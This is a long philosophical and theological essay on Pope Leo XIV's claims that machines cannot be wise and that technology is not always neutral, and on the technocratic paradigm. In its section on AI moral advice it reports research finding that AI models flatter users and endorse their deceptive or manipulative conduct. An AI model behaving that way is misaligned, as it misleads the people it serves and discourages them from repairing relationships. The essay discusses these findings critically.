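Aquinas used the word "wisdom" in several related ways. As an intellectual virtue, it is the ability to consider the highest causes of things and to judge and order everything else in their light. It therefore concerns the purpose of all things, rather than a single subject like geometry or medicine. People can also be wise within a field. Aquinas's example is the architect, who plans the house and directs the labourers who trim the wood. Prudence is practical wisdom about how to act. Aquinas ranked wisdom as a gift of the Holy Spirit above all of these. This gift depends on charity, the love of God.

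Aquinas explained the gift of wisdom by distinguishing two ways of judging correctly. One person can judge correctly about chastity because he has studied moral theory, and another because he is chaste and has a feel for it. Aquinas called the second way connaturality and thought the gift of wisdom was of that kind, so such wisdom cannot be separated from what the wise person loves.

Leo, an Augustinian, seems to have this tradition in mind. In a July 2025 message to Catholic universities (Holy See, 2025), he quoted Augustine as saying that the soul has no light of its own, and that it grows brighter as it moves towards unchanging truth and darker as it moves away. Having a soul is therefore not enough to make someone wise. *Antiqua et Nova* takes a more practical definition from Francis, who describes wisdom of the heart as the virtue that lets people "integrate the whole and its parts,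 our decisions and their consequences".

The Italian version of the Chiclayo speech also hints at the practical kind of wisdom. It uses "saggezza", which suggests good sense about life, for what machines lack, and "sapienza", the more learned and biblical word, for Saint Turibius's wisdom. But Leo was speaking Spanish, and the Spanish "sabiduría" covers both, so this is weak evidence.

Psychologists have had to define wisdom in a way they can score. Paul Baltes and Ursula Staudinger, in *Wisdom* (2000), treated it as expertise in the conduct and meaning of life. In their Berlin studies, people thought aloud about a problem such as a fifteen-year-old girl who wants to marry at once. Trained raters then scored the answers from 1 to 7 on five criteria:

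- knowledge of facts about life
- knowledge of how to handle its problems
- attention to the person's age and circumstances
- tolerance of differing values
- awareness of uncertainty

A flat "no, she is too young" scores badly. Someone giving a better answer might ask whether she is dying or lives in a culture where such marriages are usual. Later researchers put more weight on reasoning habits, such as recognising the limits of one's own knowledge and looking at a conflict from the other side.

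Not all psychologists accept that this is wisdom. In *Wisdom as Expert Knowledge System* (2004), Monika Ardelt objected that the Berlin method measures knowledge about wisdom. She argued that a wise person's insight becomes theoretical knowledge once it is written down, and becomes wisdom again only when it changes a reader. Her own questionnaire therefore asks about compassion and self-examination as well as understanding. She and Aquinas could probably have agreed on much of this. A chatbot could get a high score from the Berlin raters without having anything she would call wisdom.

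### The argument that machines cannot be wise

Leo gives no argument for the claim in Chiclayo. One can be put together from Aquinas and the dicasteries:

1. To be wise, one must understand what matters most, love it, and judge particular things accordingly.
2. Only a being with an intellect and a will can understand and love in this way.
3. In material beings, intellect and will belong to a rational soul, which is the form of a living human body.
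4. A computer is an artefact that carries out calculations and has no such soul.
5. Therefore no computer can be wise, however good its answers are.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject one of them. Someone who follows the Berlin researchers will reject the definition of wisdom, since a system that reliably gave excellent answers would be wise by their definition. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) takes roughly this view, treating wisdom largely as a set of strategies for hard problems, including knowing when one might be wrong and weighing other people's perspectives. It proposes building them into AI.

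Functionalists reject the claim about the soul. Functionalism, which Hilary Putnam and others developed in the 1960s, defines mental states by what they do. Pain, for example, is whatever state typically results from damage and leads to distress and avoidance. A mind could be made of neurons or silicon, just as a mousetrap can be made of wood or steel. If understanding and caring are also defined by what they do, a machine with the right organisation would understand and care.

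John Searle's reply in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) is still the best known. He imagined himself in a room, following English instructions for matching Chinese symbols so well that people outside took him for a Chinese speaker, though he understood no Chinese. Functionalists usually answer that the whole system of man, rules and room understands it. Searle's argument is persuasive against the idea that good answers prove understanding, but less so as a proof that no machine could understand. Searle himself thought brains were machines of a kind.

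The dicasteries reject functionalism too, but they use the word for both a theory about the mind and the habit of valuing people by the work they can do. They fear this habit will follow if people treat human and artificial intelligence as equivalent. They insist that an unconscious patient has full dignity, but a philosopher can agree entirely and still be a functionalist about pain.

### Turing's replies

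The British mathematician Alan Turing answered two of these objections in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), where he proposed judging a machine by whether its written conversation could pass for a person's. Machines can now do this. In Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), judges held five-minute text conversations with a person and a program at the same time. They picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona. People still dispute whether passing the test shows that a machine is thinking.

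The theological objection, as Turing put it, is that thinking is a function of the immortal soul, which God has given to people and not to animals or machines. He replied that this restricts God's power. God could surely give a soul to an elephant if he saw fit, presumably along with a better brain, and the same goes for a machine. Building such machines would no more usurp God's power to create souls than having children does.

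A follower of Aquinas can answer that the soul is a form, which makes an object the kind of thing it is, whereas Turing imagines it as something God can add to any suitable object. An elephant with a rational soul would be a new kind of animal, and a computer with one would no longer be just a computer. This is an objection to Turing's wording, but it doesn't show that people could never build something fit to receive a rational soul. Catholics already accept that technicians can be involved in a soul's arrival. The Vatican condemned in vitro fertilisation in 1987 but still insisted that children conceived that way have full human dignity.

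Turing's source for the argument from consciousness was the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing replied that, by this standard, the only way to be sure that anyone thinks is to be that person, but that in practice people follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He expected most people to extend this convention to a machine that could discuss its sonnet sensibly under questioning.

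This reply is weaker now than it was in 1950. People credit one another with feelings partly because they have similar bodies and childhoods. A language model has learned from a vast amount of human writing about feelings, so it would talk convincingly about them whether or not it had any. Its words are therefore poor evidence either way. No existing test settles the matter, which is a problem both for people who are sure that machines are conscious and for those who are sure they never could be.

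### Good advice without a wise adviser

Even if the argument succeeds and no machine can be wise, it would not follow that people should ignore what machines tell them, because what matters to someone asking for advice is mostly whether the advice is good. The Book of Proverbs is paper and ink, but it has helped generations of readers become wiser. A thermometer gives useful readings without knowing what heat is.

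This has two limits. First, wise people wrote the Proverbs and others have tested them for centuries, while a chatbot composes a new answer each time. A person who cannot yet judge well may be unable to tell a sound answer from one that is merely plausible. Second, Leo was telling students to become wise, which no adviser can do for them. A student who asks a program what to do about every quarrel might act well each time without learning how to handle one.

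### AI moral advice

Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o answer fifty dilemmas from "The Ethicist", the New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Nine hundred Americans rated the advice, and on average they found GPT-4o's slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

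Public ratings show what people like, and people may like the wrong things. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that eleven AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they rated the flattering answers as better and trusted them more.

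In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) tested models for consistency. They gave models and a representative sample of 285 Americans 22 dilemmas, then ran two larger follow-ups. The models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good, but they had a stronger bias towards inaction. Most also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice, a sign that they had not grasped what was at stake.

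These results are evidence about wisdom as the Berlin researchers measured it, because they concern the quality of answers to difficult questions about life. The results are mixed, and companies have since replaced the models involved, so the faults may now be smaller. They are not evidence about Aquinas's gift of wisdom, because he would want to know what the adviser loves, and no rating of the advice can reveal that.

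### Mathematics

AI's most spectacular successes in 2026 have been in mathematics, but a model's skill at mathematics is a poor guide to its moral reasoning. In *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) scored models' reasoning about 1,000 moral scenarios against more than 23,000 criteria from experts. They found that the models' results on mathematics, coding and science tests did not predict their moral reasoning scores.

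In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. A month earlier, OpenAI had posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so the 372 were roughly 9% of the total. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong author djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined.

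Aquinas would have classed all this as science, the knowledge of one subject, not wisdom. But it does weaken the dicasteries' footnote about creative thought. Finding a proof that had escaped mathematicians for more than a century takes more than calculation in the ordinary sense, because it requires choosing a promising route among endless bad ones. Even if human creativity can't be programmed, programs can evidently produce the kind of results it does.

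The distinction between *ratio* and *intellectus* holds up better. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, September 2026), twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, accepted that AI can solve major problems. But they called solving them only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. A correct proof cannot show whether its author, human or machine, understood why the theorem is true.

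### Research judgement

Deciding which problems and findings are worth attention is closer to what Aquinas's architect does. Baig, Joren and Benton tested a form of this in *TASTE* (August 2026) by showing models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asking which was better. The best model matched experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. With 92 pairs, the margin of error on that 60% is about ten points either way, so the model was clearly worse than people and may have been no better than guessing. In a rerun that Sarah Wang reported in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, below it.

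Judging by the human figure, experts also disagree almost a quarter of the time, so the labels are informed opinions and may sometimes be wrong. Still, the newer models were much stronger at mathematics but no better at this, which suggests that the two abilities can develop separately.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on its own work. Staff graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees, and no model met it on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models, however, reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key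 findings.

Most of these are failures of professional skill that better training may well fix, so they give little support to Leo's claim that machines *cannot* be wise. But Epoch's finding that the models preferred their own output to better work by humans does concern wisdom as psychologists measure it. Knowing when someone else has done better is part of recognising one's own limits, though many people with rational souls also find this difficult.

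## Whether technology is neutral

The official translations of the Chiclayo speech differ most over whether technology is neutral. In the English text, Leo XIV says that technology is "not always" neutral and that its forms "at times" bear the imprint, interests and ambitions of the people who design and control it. In the Italian text, he says that it is "never" neutral and that every form of it ("ogni sua forma") bears them.

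A translator's slip is unlikely, because someone would have had to get both "never" and "every" wrong in the same direction. Leo almost certainly made the weaker claim in Spanish. Robles Sosa's report, published about five hours after the meeting was due to start, has "no siempre es neutra" (is not always neutral) and "a veces sus formas" (at times its forms). The report uses indirect speech, but it follows the official wording so closely that Robles Sosa was probably working from the Spanish text or a recording. The Lima newspaper Trome also used "no siempre es neutra" to title a video that day, *¡LANZA ADVERTENCIA! Papa León XIV ALERTA sobre la TECNOLOGÍA* (2026). The Holy See links to a video with the original sound, which is the final authority on what Leo said aloud.

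The Italian text may preserve an earlier draft, though that is a guess. It is certainly closer to Francis, who told G7 leaders in June 2024 that no innovation is neutral and that technology always includes the worldview of its inventors.

The encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* does not obviously settle the matter. Ayala Ramírez (2026), in *La tecnología es ambigua y no es neutral*, a column for a Catholic newspaper in Washington, reads it as clearly making two different claims, that technology is ambiguous and that it is not neutral. In his summary of paragraph 9, technology can heal, connect and educate, but it can also divide, discard and create new injustices. People who think technology is neutral can agree, since they also expect people to use tools well and badly. In paragraph 5, Leo asks who holds technological power and what they want to do with it, and observes that private companies,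 often richer than governments, have replaced states as the main drivers of innovation. This is a point about the owners of technology, so it too is compatible with neutrality. As Ayala Ramírez summarises them, the two paragraphs fit either version of the speech.

### What it would mean for a technology to carry a value

According to the value-neutrality thesis, technologies carry no values of their own and only their uses are good or bad. A weak denial of the thesis is that some technologies carry values, and a strong denial is that all of them do. Leo's wording is a weak denial in English and a strong one in Italian. The Spanish philosopher Adela Cortina, whom Ayala Ramírez cites, also takes the strong view. She thinks algorithms inevitably absorb the biases and interests of the people who design and finance them.

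Much of the disagreement comes from the word "carry", which can mean at least three things:

- **Intention:** the designer built the thing to serve a particular end. Some city councils put armrests in the middle of park benches so that homeless people cannot lie down on them.
- **Ease of use:** the design makes some actions easy and others hard, whatever anyone intended. A flight of steps keeps out wheelchair users even if the architect never thought about them.
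- **Required arrangement:** the technology works only if people organise themselves in a certain way. A busy railway needs a timetable and somebody with the authority to stop the trains.

### Pitt's case for neutrality

Joseph Pitt, an American philosopher of technology, defends the thesis that technology is neutral in *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"* (2014). He thinks that only people have values, because to value something is to prefer it in a way that moves one to act, and a bridge has no preferences. He asks anyone who claims that a bridge contains a value to point to it. The engineers' drawings show lengths, loads and materials, but nothing that corresponds to racism or generosity. Large projects also involve politicians, engineers, financiers and builders who want different things, so it is hard to decide whose values the bridge is supposed to contain.

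Pitt thinks technology matters morally, but that people should direct their praise and blame at whoever made the decisions. He thinks talk of values in objects makes it easier for decision-makers to escape blame. Leo could accept much of this. A forged banknote bears the imprint of the forger's ambitions without having any itself, and Leo's sentence requires only that technology bear the imprint of people's ambitions in the same way.

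### Winner, and Moses's bridges

The best-known case against neutrality is by the American political theorist Langdon Winner, whose essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) argued that people sometimes settle a political dispute by building something. In the 1880s, the McCormick company, which made harvesting machines in Chicago, installed expensive moulding machines in its foundry. They produced worse castings at a higher cost, but they let the company get rid of the skilled men who had organised the local union. After three years the union had been broken, and the company abandoned the machines.

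Winner's more famous example concerns Robert Moses, the official who built much of New York's road network. He took it from Robert Caro's biography *The Power Broker* (1974), which relied on the word of one of Moses's associates. According to the story, Moses had about 200 bridges over the Long Island parkways built too low for buses. Poor and Black New Yorkers, many of whom had no car, would then have trouble getting to Jones Beach, the public park Moses was proudest of.

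In *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999), the German sociologist Bernward Joerges showed that Winner's version of this story is flawed. The authorities already banned buses and lorries from parkways, so Moses did not need low bridges to keep them off. Other American parkways had low bridges too, because planners designed them for pleasure drives in private cars and higher bridges cost more. Buses could also reach the beach by ordinary roads.

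Joerges's account of Moses's motives is still open to dispute. In 2017 the planning historian Thomas Campanella compared bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway with those on similar roads north of the city and found that Moses's were roughly a foot lower on average. Moses may well have wanted to keep bus passengers out. But the ban on buses was the main barrier, and a later government that lifted the ban could have rebuilt the bridges or sent the buses another way. This supports Joerges's more general point that objects like these usually get their political force from the laws and organisations around them.

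Winner's argument holds even without his best story. The McCormick machines are still an example of intention. He also described the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California developed without meaning to harm anyone. Only large farms could afford it, and the number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. Pitt would reasonably attribute that decline as much to prices and farm policy as to the machine.

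### Four technologies

A kitchen knife is the best case for neutrality. Its maker intends it for cutting food, anyone can use it, and it requires no particular kind of society. Even so, three British emergency doctors argued in the *British Medical Journal* in 2005 that shops should stop selling long, pointed kitchen knives. The ten chefs they consulted did not think the point was essential, and the doctors believed blunter tips would prevent some fatal stabbings. The usual shape therefore makes stabbing easier than it has to be. This is a reason to redesign the knife, but it would be odd to infer that the knife reflects anyone's ambitions.

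A nuclear power station does require a social arrangement. Winner thought the atomic bomb needed a strict, centralised chain of command, and he worried that guarding plutonium would push societies with nuclear power in the same direction. The record since then supports a more modest claim. Both democracies and dictatorships have built reactors, and a state-owned company runs France's while private firms own many of the American ones. But every country with reactors needs guards, trained operators, inspectors who can order a shutdown, and people to look after the waste for thousands of years. A village can run its own solar panels but not a reactor. Pitt could reply that all this follows from people's wish to avoid radiation, which is a value. But nearly everyone holds that value, so this objection makes little practical difference.

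A recommendation feed is a harder case for Pitt. The program has to put posts in some order, so somebody has to decide what the order should maximise. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli et al., 2025) reports a study in which 806 Twitter users saw posts that the company's algorithm had picked for them and posts in order of time. Among the political posts, 62% of those the algorithm picked expressed anger, compared with 52% of the others, and users did not prefer the political posts that the algorithm picked. Twitter had its software aim for clicks and replies, which anger attracts, so this could happen without anyone at the company wanting angrier users. Ordering posts by time avoids this but favours people who post constantly, so no setting treats everyone alike.

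The choices go much further with a chatbot, because it writes about politics and morality. A company first trains a model on an enormous amount of text, then adjusts it by rewarding the kinds of answers the company prefers. It usually adds a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. The company can influence the answers at each stage, and researchers can measure the result.

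### Models from different countries and companies

Buyl and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, had seventeen models describe 4,339 political figures in English and Chinese. In a separate step, each model rated how favourable its description had been. Western models tended to describe people associated with human rights and liberal democracy more favourably, while Chinese models tended to favour people associated with state control of the economy and national stability. Models from American companies also differed from one another, and Google's was especially favourable to figures linked with inclusion and equality.

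This method avoids a known weakness of simpler tests. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger and colleagues (2024) found that models' answers to a popular political questionnaire changed when the researchers reworded the questions or let the models answer freely instead of choosing an option. But Buyl and colleagues also found that a single model's judgements shifted with the language of the question. The model had the same makers in both languages, so part of what looks like a company's ideology must come from the text people have written in each language.

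Pan and Xu (2026) came closer to separating these causes in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. They asked Chinese and American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeatedly, in Chinese and English. DeepSeek refused 36% of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while the models from OpenAI and Meta refused fewer than 3%. The Chinese models were more restrictive than the American ones even in English, so Chinese-language training text cannot fully explain the difference. Since 2023, Chinese regulations have required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". The models' answers therefore partly reflect a government's influence, which fits Leo's phrase about those who design *and control* technology.

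### When a company changes the instructions

A public incident involving Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, is the clearest evidence that instructions shape a chatbot's answers. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated subjects such as baseball. xAI said someone had changed the system prompt without authorisation to make Grok give a particular response on a political topic. The company then started publishing its prompts.

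That September, The New York Times used those published prompts to test how Grok answered 41 political questions under successive versions of its instructions. By the 11 July version, answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, mostly on government and the economy, and answers to about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues. Musk had publicly complained about Grok's answer that misinformation was the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and after the next update Grok named low birth rates instead.

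This is better evidence than a comparison between countries, because the instructions changed while the company, the language and the questions stayed the same. It also answers Pitt's challenge to point to the value, because the instruction is a sentence that anyone can read. Pitt could still say that the sentence expresses xAI's values, just as a letter expresses its author's, and that the software has none. That seems right, but the software still passes the company's opinions on to users, who usually aren't told where they came from.

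Companies can also train for balance. In November 2025 Anthropic tested six models with 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair seeking the same kind of help from opposite political sides. Its two models treated both sides alike about 95% of the time, compared with 97% for Google's, 96% for Grok, 89% for OpenAI's and 66% for Meta's. Anthropic designed the test and used one of its own models as the main grader, so its score deserves some caution, although two competitors did slightly better. A model can help both sides equally well with an essay and still lean one way when someone asks for its view, so Grok's high score does not contradict the Times.

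Even-handedness is also a value, and somebody has to decide where it applies. A company may want balance on tax rates, but presumably not on whether slavery was wrong. Many questions fall between those two, such as abortion and euthanasia, where Leo himself would not accept that the balanced answer is right.

### Which denial the evidence supports

The evidence on language models is enough to establish the weak denial of neutrality, that at least some technologies carry their makers' values, both by intention and through what the product makes easy. It also supports a stronger conclusion about chatbots. Any chatbot that people can ask about politics has to answer, refuse or change the subject. None of these is neutral, so every such chatbot reflects a choice about how to respond or a failure to make one.

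It cannot establish the strong denial, because experiments on chatbots are not evidence about knives. The strong denial is defensible if "carrying a value" only means making some actions easier than others, which every tool does. The Italian sentence is a stronger claim, that the interests and ambitions of particular people are present in every form of technology. It is hard to see whose ambitions are present in a wheel or a wooden spoon. The wording that Leo seems to have spoken is therefore the better supported of the two.

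The wording also changes the advice that follows. Leo says that technology must "for this reason" be studied "with a clear mind and a pure heart". If every technology bears its controllers' ambitions, students only have to find out whose ambitions those are, but if only some do, students first have to find out whether a given technology does.

The clear mind is the easier half to put into practice. Students at USAT can put the same question to an American and a Chinese model, in Spanish and in English, and read the system prompt where a company publishes it. Some evidence suggests that knowing about AI helps. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Fisher and colleagues had 299 Americans discuss political questions with a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly made liberal, conservative or neutral. People moved towards a biased chatbot's side even when it was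 against their own party. Those who knew more about AI moved somewhat less, but the relationship was weak, so studying AI offers at best partial protection.

The phrase "a pure heart" recalls the Sermon on the Mount, where Jesus promises that the pure in heart will see God. Augustine took this to mean that wrong desires cloud a person's sight. In a secular version of this idea, psychologists find that people examine unwelcome claims more strictly than welcome ones. A student who agrees with a chatbot's politics is therefore the least likely to look for the instructions it was given.

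Ignacio Ellacuría, the Jesuit rector of a university in El Salvador, where soldiers murdered him in 1989, gave a more demanding account of what the heart should want. In a 1979 article that Ayala Ramírez discusses, he held that nobody can call a technology ethically good without judging it from the standpoint of the oppressed majority. Students can learn from this whose experience to ask about, although it doesn't settle whether a technology carries values. With a chatbot in Lambayeque, for example, they might check whether a farm worker gets as good an answer about unpaid wages as the landowner does.

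Clarity and purity give students no say over what a company in California or Hangzhou puts in its next update. According to Ayala Ramírez, Leo therefore also asks in the encyclical for legal rules that can contain technological power. Requiring companies to publish their system prompts would be a modest start. It would let outsiders repeat the Times's test on any chatbot, though it would not reveal the values a company had put in during training.

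## The technocratic paradigm and the purpose of a university

Right after asking his listeners for a clear mind and a pure heart, Leo warned them that the greatest threat they face is submission to the technocratic paradigm, which reduces reality to data and is devoted to efficiency. This risk is the "most deadly" one in the English text and the "most insidious" in the Italian.

"Insidious" suits the idea better than "letal" ("lethal"), the word Leo seems to have used in Spanish. Nobody can count the deaths a way of thinking causes, but it is easy to imagine an administrator who improves her figures every year and at some point stops asking what they are for.

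### From Guardini to *Magnifica Humanitas*

The popes took much of the idea from Romano Guardini (1885–1968), an Italian-born German priest and philosopher. In his *Letters from Lake Como*, written in the 1920s, he contrasted a sailing boat, whose crew has to understand wind and water, with an ocean liner, whose passengers hardly notice the sea. He did not want to go back to sailing boats. He worried that people had gained enormous power over nature without developing the character to govern that power, a concern he expanded on in *The End of the Modern World* (1950). Jorge Bergoglio, the future Pope Francis, went to Germany in 1986 to work on a doctorate about Guardini but never finished it.

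Francis finally used the material in *Laudato si'* (2015), his encyclical on the environment. After praising modern medicine and engineering, he criticizes an attitude in which a person uses logical procedures to control something outside himself, such as a forest, as if it had no shape or purpose of its own. He thinks this attitude has spread from the laboratory into economics and politics, so that people expect growth and new technology to end hunger without anyone having to change how they live. He adds that specialists each see a fragment of a problem and miss the whole.

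In *Laudate Deum* (2023), a shorter letter on the climate, Francis extended the idea to AI. He wrote that the newest technologies are based on the notion of a human being without limits, and that the paradigm therefore feeds on itself. He also called the assumption that future inventions will solve every problem "homicidal pragmatism", a phrase close to Leo's "deadly".

In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo credits Francis with the idea of the technocratic paradigm and defines it as the tendency to let "the logic of efficiency, control and profit alone" shape people's decisions. He repeats Guardini's remark, which Francis had also quoted, that "contemporary man has not been trained to use power well". Leo accepts that AI, robotics and biotechnology can greatly serve human development, but thinks their power can also spread the paradigm faster.

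Leo's definition in Chiclayo leaves out the encyclical's mention of control and profit, and adds the claim about reducing reality to material data. It also drops the word "alone", which is a more important change. Under the encyclical's definition, a hospital manager who watches her costs has not submitted to the technocratic paradigm if she considers other things too.

### Technocracy, scientism, capitalism and "technique"

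The name "technocratic paradigm" is misleading, because technocracy usually means rule by experts. Peru's central bank is a good example of such rule. Its economists have mostly kept inflation low through a decade in which the country had more than half a dozen presidents. They work out how to preserve monetary stability, but the bank doesn't fit the paradigm, because the constitution sets that goal for them. An elected politician with no expertise can adopt the paradigm by judging schools only on cost per pupil.

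Scientism, the belief that science is the only real source of knowledge, is closer to the part of Leo's definition about material data. But an astronomer can hold that belief without caring about efficiency, and may spend thirty years studying galaxies that have no practical use.

The technocratic paradigm overlaps with capitalism in the pursuit of profit, but it can also exist without capitalism. Soviet planners had no shareholders, yet they diverted the rivers that fed the Aral Sea to grow cotton. The sea lost most of its water, which left the fishing towns without a livelihood.

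The technocratic paradigm most closely resembles what the French sociologist Jacques Ellul called "technique". In *La Technique* (1954), published in English as *The Technological Society*, he used the word for all the methods people adopt because they are the most efficient, in propaganda and sport as much as in factories. Ellul, a Protestant, shared many of the popes' fears, but he thought technique largely follows its own course, because anyone who refuses a more efficient method loses to those who adopt it. Francis, by contrast, insists in *Laudato si'* that people are still free to limit and direct technology.

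Arms races largely fit Ellul's view, but governments did agree in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Leo's appeal to students to resist depends on Francis being mostly right, because it would be pointless if nobody could do so.

### What efficiency buys

Many people who work in public health would find this criticism ungrateful, because efficiency saves lives. Health economists measure the benefit of a treatment in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. One QALY is a year in full health, or two years at half of full health. NICE, which decides which treatments the health service in England should fund, normally accepts a cost of no more than £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY, a range it raised in 2026. For some very rare diseases it has accepted up to £300,000. Economists at the University of York estimated in 2015 that the health service gains one QALY for roughly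 every £13,000 it spends on existing care. Prices have risen since, so £20,000 is a cautious figure today.

Suppose the service has £30 million to spend. The healthy years it can buy are the budget divided by the cost of each year:

| Use of the £30 million | Cost per healthy year | Healthy years gained |
|---|---|---|
| A drug for a very rare disease | £300,000 | 100 |
| A new drug at the top of the normal range | £35,000 | about 860 |
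| More of the existing care | £20,000 | 1,500 |

If the service buys the drug for the rare disease, other patients lose 1,400 more healthy years than the recipients gain. Those losses are easy to overlook because they are spread across thousands of people who each wait a little longer for a scan or an operation.

The gap is far wider for a donor who can spend money anywhere. GiveWell, an American organisation that evaluates charities, estimates that preventing malaria saves a life, usually a small child's, for about $5,000. At that price, £30 million (about $40 million) would save 8,000 children. If each lived another sixty years, that would be 480,000 years of life. A donor who refused to look at such numbers because they disliked reducing people to data would be letting children die for a principle. Spending efficiently also helps the poor here, since money does most where people lack the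 basics.

This is a serious objection to the view that efficiency is bad, but Leo does not have to hold that view. Efficiency is a ratio between what people get and what they spend, so somebody has to decide what is worth getting before anyone can calculate it. The QALY contains such a decision. If a woman's disability gives each of her years a weight of 0.7, then ten more years of her life count as seven, and saving her counts for less than saving someone without a disability. In 2010 the US Congress restricted the use of such measures in deciding what Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, covers. NICE also departs from getting the most years for the money, since it is willing to pay more for rare diseases. These disputes are about what a health service is for, not about the arithmetic, and measuring efficiency does not help answer that question.

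So efficiency is a good means but a bad final end. Between 2005 and 2009, managers at Stafford Hospital in England cut staff to save money and concentrated on financial and waiting-time targets, while some patients went without water or lay in soiled sheets. A public inquiry strongly criticised those priorities in 2013. A critic might still call the technocratic paradigm a straw man, on the grounds that nobody ever treated efficiency as a final end. Hardly anyone would say that efficiency matters more than people, but the managers did not need to believe this to act as they did. They only had to attend to what their superiors measured. Their conduct is a good example of what Leo means in the encyclical when he warns against a tool that "becomes the standard by which everything is judged".

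Data also helped to expose the hospital. Regulators investigated partly because its death rate was unusually high. Patients' families had already been complaining, and the statistics made them harder to ignore.

### The optimists' figures

The American investor Marc Andreessen went further than defending efficiency, arguing in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that more technology can solve any material problem, including those that technology caused. The best evidence for this optimism is the improvement in the lives of the world's poorest people.

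The number of people in extreme poverty, which the World Bank now defines as living on less than $3 a day, fell from about 2.3 billion in 1990 to about 800 million in 2025, although the world's population grew by nearly three billion. Child mortality also fell sharply, with United Nations estimates putting deaths before the age of five at 93 per 1,000 children in 1990 and 37 in 2023. At the 1990 rate, about seven million more children would have died in 2023. Vaccines, treated mosquito nets and rehydration salts, which cost a few cents a packet, account for much of the decline in child deaths.

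These figures are awkward for one of the texts Leo relies on. In the encyclical he quotes Paul VI's 1970 warning that scientific and economic progress without moral and social progress "will in the long run go against man". About one child in seven died before the age of five when Paul VI said this, and about one in twenty-seven does now. A defender could say that the long run is not over, but then it is hard to know what would count against the warning. A better defence is that moral and social progress did accompany the technology, because governments and charities decided that poor children should have vaccines their parents could not pay for.

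Recent events support that second answer. In December 2025 the Gates Foundation estimated that child deaths would rise that year for the first time this century, from 4.6 million to 4.8 million. Vaccines were as good as ever, but rich countries had made deep cuts in health aid. The optimists are right that technology made most of the improvement possible, though people still have to want the improvement and pay for it, as Leo says. He also treats a lack of technology as a wrong in itself. In the encyclical, he lists "individuals and peoples hindered or denied access to basic technologies" among the injustices of the digital age.

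### What Leo asked of the university

Leo wants a university to be a place "where intelligence does not bow to utility", and he thinks this attitude will free it from the temptation to produce only a skilled workforce. ICN took the remark about utility as a thinly veiled comment on the race between American and Chinese AI companies. That reading seems unlikely, since the surrounding sentences are about faith, reason and the labour market. Robles Sosa reports that Leo described this market as "exclusivo y muy competitivo" (exclusive and very competitive). "Exclusive" is important because he goes on to talk about the people the market shuts out.

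Later in the same speech, he asked for research "to reduce social distances and heal society's wounds", as Crónica Viva quotes him in Spanish, and for professors to turn their skills into works of social justice. These practical aims are compatible with his earlier request if truth comes first and usefulness second. A chemist testing a village's wells serves the villagers only if she reports the arsenic she finds, even when a mining company is paying for the laboratory.

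Leo had already taken up this theme in May, when, within one week, he sent a message to the Bolivian Catholic University for its sixtieth anniversary and visited the Sapienza in Rome. In *Education as resistance*, Spadaro (2026) draws on both addresses to describe a world where knowledge may become an instrument of domination and competition crushes the young. Spadaro, a Jesuit who admires Leo, also reports the question Leo put to the Sapienza's lecturers: "Do I trust my students?" In Rome Leo emphasised what competition does to students inside the system, while in Chiclayo he said more about the people it leaves out.

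He had been thinking about universities for much longer than that. According to the book of his USAT speeches, he was inducted as Grand Chancellor in 2014, when he was the diocese's administrator and not yet its bishop. His letter at the front of the book contains an earlier version of what he told the Chiclayo audience about service, listening and hope. He also writes there that USAT trains "not only professionals, but witnesses of Christ", a more devotional version of his point about skilled labour.

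The list of his speeches shows that he was not hostile to business. In 2015 he spoke at the launch of the university's services for companies and at an industrial forum that USAT held with Peru's National Society of Industries. In the prologue, the rector Patricia Campos remembers him as a chancellor who let the staff govern "without coercion". She is praising a man who had just become pope, so her account is probably incomplete, but it fits what he says about listening.

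### *Ex Corde Ecclesiae*

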